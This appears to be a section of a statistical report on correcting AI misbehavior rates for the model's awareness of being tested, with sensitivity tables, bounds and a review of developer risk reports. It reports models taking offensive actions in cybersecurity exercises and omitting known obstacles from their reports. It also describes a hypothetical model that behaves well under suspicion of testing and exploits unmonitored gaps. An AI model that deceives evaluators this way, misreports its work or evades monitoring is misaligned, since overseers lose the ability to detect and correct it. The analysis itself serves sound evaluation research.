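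In the published evidence, awareness of being tested doesn't shift behavior in the same direction for all models and tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more on some tests when researchers suppressed this awareness, while Gemini behaved worse than usual when it took a scenario for a puzzle. Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic edited one transcript from these incidents to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. It therefore didn't need to believe it was in a simulation to misbehave, but a single edited transcript isn't enough to determine whether that belief made misbehavior more likely.

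Testers can look for the direction in their own model with the randomized cues described earlier. This is much easier than estimating the slope of m(c), because they don't have to measure *c*. If the cue works only by raising suspicion, a fall in misbehavior means that the curve slopes down on average over the range of *c* that the cue covers. In the earlier example, a cue lowered misbehavior from 5.4% to 2.1%. With 1,000 runs in each half, that difference is almost four times its standard error, so the testers could be confident of the direction even though their estimate of the slope remained imprecise.

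The experiment would still cover only levels of credence that occur in the tests. If testers assume that the curve keeps the same direction at lower levels, they should report that assumption as a judgment about the model.

### Varying the deployment shares and the transport assumption

Bounds cover every possible rate in the untrusted group, whereas in a sensitivity analysis testers recalculate the estimate for each value in a range they find plausible. They need to do this for the share of deployment at low credence and for the extent to which transport fails.

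A simple measure of how far the transport assumption fails is the misbehavior rate of low-credence runs in deployment divided by their misbehavior rate in tests. The assumption sets this ratio to 1. The table applies other ratios to the 1,000-run example. In the 50% column, middle- and high-credence runs make up 30% and 20% of deployment. The other two columns split the remainder four to one between middle and high credence, as in the original example.

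| Ratio of deployment rate to test rate at low credence | 50% of deployment at low credence | 90% at low credence | 99% at low credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1/2 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 21.9% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 25.4% | 43.5% | 47.6% |

Under the transport assumption, varying the deployment share across its whole range moves the estimate only from 7.4% to 11.9%. The ratio affects the estimate far more, so testers who spend months forecasting how suspicious the model will be with real users may be working on the less important unknown.

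Differences in context alone moved the ratio from 1 to 0.4 in the example of chats and unattended jobs, and to 3.4 for the agent that constantly meets access restrictions. Those numbers were invented, but a company can estimate the ratio for an earlier model by comparing that model's low-credence runs in tests with those in production. The new model's ratio may differ, so the earlier ratios are best used to choose a range of plausible values for it.

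Testers can also work backwards from a decision. If a company would not release a model with a deployment rate above 5%, it could release the model in the 1,000-run example only if the ratio were below 0.43. Reviewers can then discuss whether such a low ratio is believable, which is easier to judge than whether transport holds exactly.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If 90% of deployment is at low credence and the ratio is anywhere from one half to two, the 95% Wilson interval for six bad runs out of 50 gives deployment rates from about 3% to 43%.

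### Trimming the weights and extrapolating the curve

Some methods give a narrower interval from the same runs in exchange for some bias, and it's important to know the likely direction of that bias.

Survey statisticians often trim weights, capping the largest ones so that a few respondents cannot dominate the result. In the 1,000-run example, each low-credence run has a weight of 18. The table shows what happens when testers cap the weights and then divide by the new total weight.

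| Cap | Share of the estimate given to low-credence runs | Corrected rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 11.1% | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 71% | 9.5% | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 50% | 7.7% | 2.4 points |

A cap of 2 is equivalent to assuming that only half of deployment is at low credence, although the testers believe the share is 90%. Trimming always reduces the influence of the kinds of run that are rare in the tests. If the model misbehaves most in those runs, as it does here, trimming makes it look safer than it is.

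Modest trimming can still be worthwhile. If the example's group rates were the true rates, a cap of 5 would introduce a bias of 1.6 points but reduce the typical total error (the root mean square of bias and random error) from 4.1 to 3.7 points. With a cap of 2, the total error would be 4.2 points, slightly worse than with no cap. Testers never know the true rates when they choose the cap, so they should also report the untrimmed estimate. They also need to rescale the capped weights. With a cap of 5, the weights add up to 350 instead of 1,000, so the corrected rate would be 3.3% without rescaling.

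Extrapolation has a different bias. Testers choose a formula for m(c), fit it to the levels of credence they have, and read off the misbehavior rate at the levels they lack. Suppose the middle and high groups have typical credences of 0.5 and 0.9, and the testers need the rate at 0.1. A straight line through 4% and 1% gives 7%. A logistic curve, the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes, makes the log-odds of misbehavior a straight line in *c*:

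log[m(c) / (1 − m(c))] = a + b × c

This curve gives 14.7%. The corresponding deployment rates are 6.6% and 13.5%. Both formulas pass exactly through the two measured rates, so the test data do not favor either, and a curve that turns downwards below 0.5 would fit just as well. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty of the logistic forecast, whose 95% interval for the low-credence rate is about 4% to 43%.

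If testers do have low-credence runs that they trust, fitting one curve to all three groups lets the other two groups also inform the estimate of the deployment rate. Here the logistic fit gives a rate of 11.7% and lowers the standard error only slightly, from 4.1 to about 3.7 points. This is an improvement only if the curve has roughly the right shape.

### When no run in the low-credence group goes wrong

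If the model had behaved well in all 1,000 runs, the corrected rate would be 0% whatever the weights. The usual formula would also give a standard error of zero, because it estimates the variation from the bad runs.

A rate of zero in a sample is compatible with a positive true rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

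upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 0.3% limit on the misbehavior rate from all 1,000 runs may not hold in deployment, because only 50 of those runs were at low credence, and the limit for them is 5.8%. If runs like these make up 90% of deployment, the deployment rate could be as high as 5.2%, about 17 times the limit from the full set. Lowering the low-credence limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 low-credence runs, or about 20,000 runs in total if one run in 20 is at low credence.

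Labeling errors raise the limit further. In the earlier example of imperfect labels, the model believed the situation was real in only about 30% of the runs labeled "real". If that were true here, about 15 of the 50 runs would be useful, and the upper limit for the group would be 18%.

Published evaluations include clean results of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of its honeypot runs, but it voiced awareness of being tested in over 80% of them. If Anthropic ran each of the 100 prompts once, fewer than 20 runs had no voiced awareness, so the upper limit on the misbehavior rate in those runs was at least 14%. On the research sabotage prompts, the model voiced awareness every time, so the results put no limit on how often it would misbehave without suspicion. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that awareness partly explained the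 model's low deception rates.

### A model that misbehaves only when it is nearly certain

If a model misbehaves in none of 50 low-credence runs, more such runs would eventually reveal a hidden problem, but in a harder case they would not.

Imagine a model that compares what it could gain by misbehaving with what it would lose if the situation turned out to be a test. Let G be the gain if the situation is real and L the loss if it is a test. Misbehaving has a positive expected value when:

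(1 − c) × G > c × L, which means c < G / (G + L)

If being caught in a test would cost the model 99 times what it stands to gain, it will misbehave only when its test credence is below 0.01. (A model that also feared detection in real use would set a lower threshold.)

Suppose the model behaves well in every test, and its lowest credence that it is being tested in any of those runs is 0.05. Reweighting, trimming the weights, and fitting a curve to the results all then estimate a misbehavior rate of zero, because no misbehavior was observed. But if the model's credence is below 0.01 in half of real use, and it misbehaves in 20% of that half, the deployment rate is 10%.

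Broad credence groups can hide a lack of overlap between test runs and deployment. If the low group ran from 0 to 0.2, the two would seem to overlap, even though all the group's test runs were above 0.05 and half of deployment was below it. Bounds are more informative here. Testers who treat everything below 0.05 as uncovered, and who think it makes up at least half of deployment, would have to report an upper limit of at least 50%.

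Such a model may not exist. It would need goals worth hiding, a fairly precise sense of its own uncertainty, and enough self-control never to act too early. If it never became nearly certain that its users were real, it would never cross the threshold. Needham and colleagues found that models guess "test" too often, which is mildly reassuring, but newer models may be more accurate.

This case falls under what Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, calls "context-dependent" misalignment, which occurs under conditions narrow enough to escape notice in training and testing. "Pervasive" misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so it would probably appear in training or testing. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the triggering context could simply be the model's confidence that it is not in training or an evaluation.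 That condition would be rare in tests but might hold in most of deployment, so a problem that looked narrow to testers could be very common among users.

Anthropic's claims allow for some difference. Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and thezvi notes that it makes this claim with less confidence. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

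### Awareness rates printed beside misbehavior rates

Developers and outside testers commonly report how often a model showed awareness of being tested and, separately, how often it misbehaved. Forkast, for example, reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Developers and testers do not usually publish bounds or sensitivity tables.

A correction most needs the misbehavior rates in aware and unaware runs, which readers can't recover from separate overall percentages for misbehavior and awareness. Suppose readers of the 1,000-run results knew only that the model misbehaved in 23 runs and was unsuspecting in 50. Anywhere from none to all of the 23 bad runs could be among those 50. Even if transport held perfectly and readers knew that 90% of deployment was at low credence, the deployment rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 41.4%. A table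 of misbehavior by level of suspicion would replace that range with a single estimate and a sampling error. Testers who label every transcript for both awareness and misbehavior already have the data for this table.

Without such a table, it is also hard to compare models. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of awareness that it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading over time.

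Whether he is right depends on the direction of the effect. Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of test runs, but the older one is suspicious in 40% of runs and the newer one in 60%. If suspicion cuts misbehavior to a tenth, the rate in unsuspecting runs would be 3.1% for the older model and 4.3% for the newer one, so the newer model would be more dangerous. If suspicion instead makes misbehavior ten times as common, the rates would be 0.43% and 0.31%, and the newer model would be less dangerous.

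Another practice is to set aside runs in which the model says it suspects a test. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was in an evaluation, and cautioned that this was far from enough. It also noted that rates might differ across models partly because it had not found the version of the setup most likely to make each model fail. Transcripts chosen this way can show that a kind of failure is possible, but the share of failures among them does not estimate the deployment rate.

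### Discounting the evidence by judgment

Risk reports use test results as part of a broader argument, and they account for evaluation awareness mostly by judgment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 discussed awareness and realism in arguing that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment. The model's system card included evaluation awareness in that assessment, alongside reward hacking and sabotage capability.

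Outside evaluators were less comfortable with the evidence. Apollo was reluctant to draw conclusions about early versions of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the 0.3% to 90.3% range, so wide that the results barely constrain the answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the sabotage report. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have made the alignment assessment less sensitive. It also pointed to some low-severity misaligned behavior that the assessment had not caught.

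Sensitivity, in the usual statistical sense, is the chance that a test raises an alarm when there is a real problem. Suppose that before the assessment, reviewers put the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned at 5%, and that the assessment never raises false alarms. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives:

| Sensitivity of the assessment | Chance of dangerous misalignment after a clean result |
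|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

At a sensitivity of 10%, the assessment has taught the reviewers almost nothing, even though the result was perfectly clean.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* claims, in thezvi's summary, that evaluation awareness only partially undermines alignment assessments. He replies that awareness could undermine them quite a bit, and that it does so much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The table helps show why the dangerous case matters. Sensitivity concerns how a dangerous model would behave in the assessment, and such a model has far more reason to hide than the models in which researchers have measured the effect of awareness. Sensitivity could therefore be very low even if the effect in ordinary models is small.

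According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims would support a rating of "very low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, but the company chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this uncertainty to recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the higher rating is not a correction for the model's awareness of being tested. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the "low" rating and refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* for the reasoning.

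Judgments like these may be sensible, but outsiders can't easily check them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the document, though they expected future reviews to have different terms. Reviewers with that access can question a discount but cannot regroup the test runs to see whether it is large enough.

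### Why developers combine several kinds of evidence

Anthropic says it responds to imperfect tests by keeping lines of argument that do not depend on realistic behavioral evaluations. Kumari reports that one of these is monitoring during deployment. Monitors observe the model at whatever credence real use produces, so the results need no reweighting. A model that misbehaves only when its credence that it is being tested is below 0.01 would do so during deployment, where it is being monitored.

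Monitoring is also more likely to catch a model that makes repeated attempts. According to thezvi's summary, the *Risk Report* argues in part that a model would have to think about a harmful plan a great deal before it succeeded even once, and would therefore get caught at least once. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. thezvi doubts that the warning signs would be distinct from the lesser misbehavior the company already detects and tolerates. The argument is also weaker for harm that a model can do in a single attempt, and it cannot replace a judgment before release, because this monitoring happens when the model is already in use.

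OpenAI also combines the two approaches. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, together with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI extends misalignment monitoring in external use to all work in which the model uses tools, which takes significant computing power. The company regards alignment as its primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer that also shows where alignment needs improvement. The same card states that evaluation awareness limits the alignment results.

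Combining several kinds of evidence is most useful when they fail for different reasons, but these may fail for the same reason. The Astra card reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that monitoring based only on the model's actions has improved. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, warns that expanding the model's hidden internal reasoning could destroy monitoring of what it writes. If a model stops writing down its suspicions, it becomes harder for testers to estimate *c* and for monitors to spot a plan.

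Hobbhahn sees no clear way to reduce evaluation awareness without the risk of only making it harder to detect. According to Kumari, Anthropic also concedes that models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in monitoring. A model that behaved well in tests because it recognized them might use the same skill to recognize which parts of its real work were not monitored.
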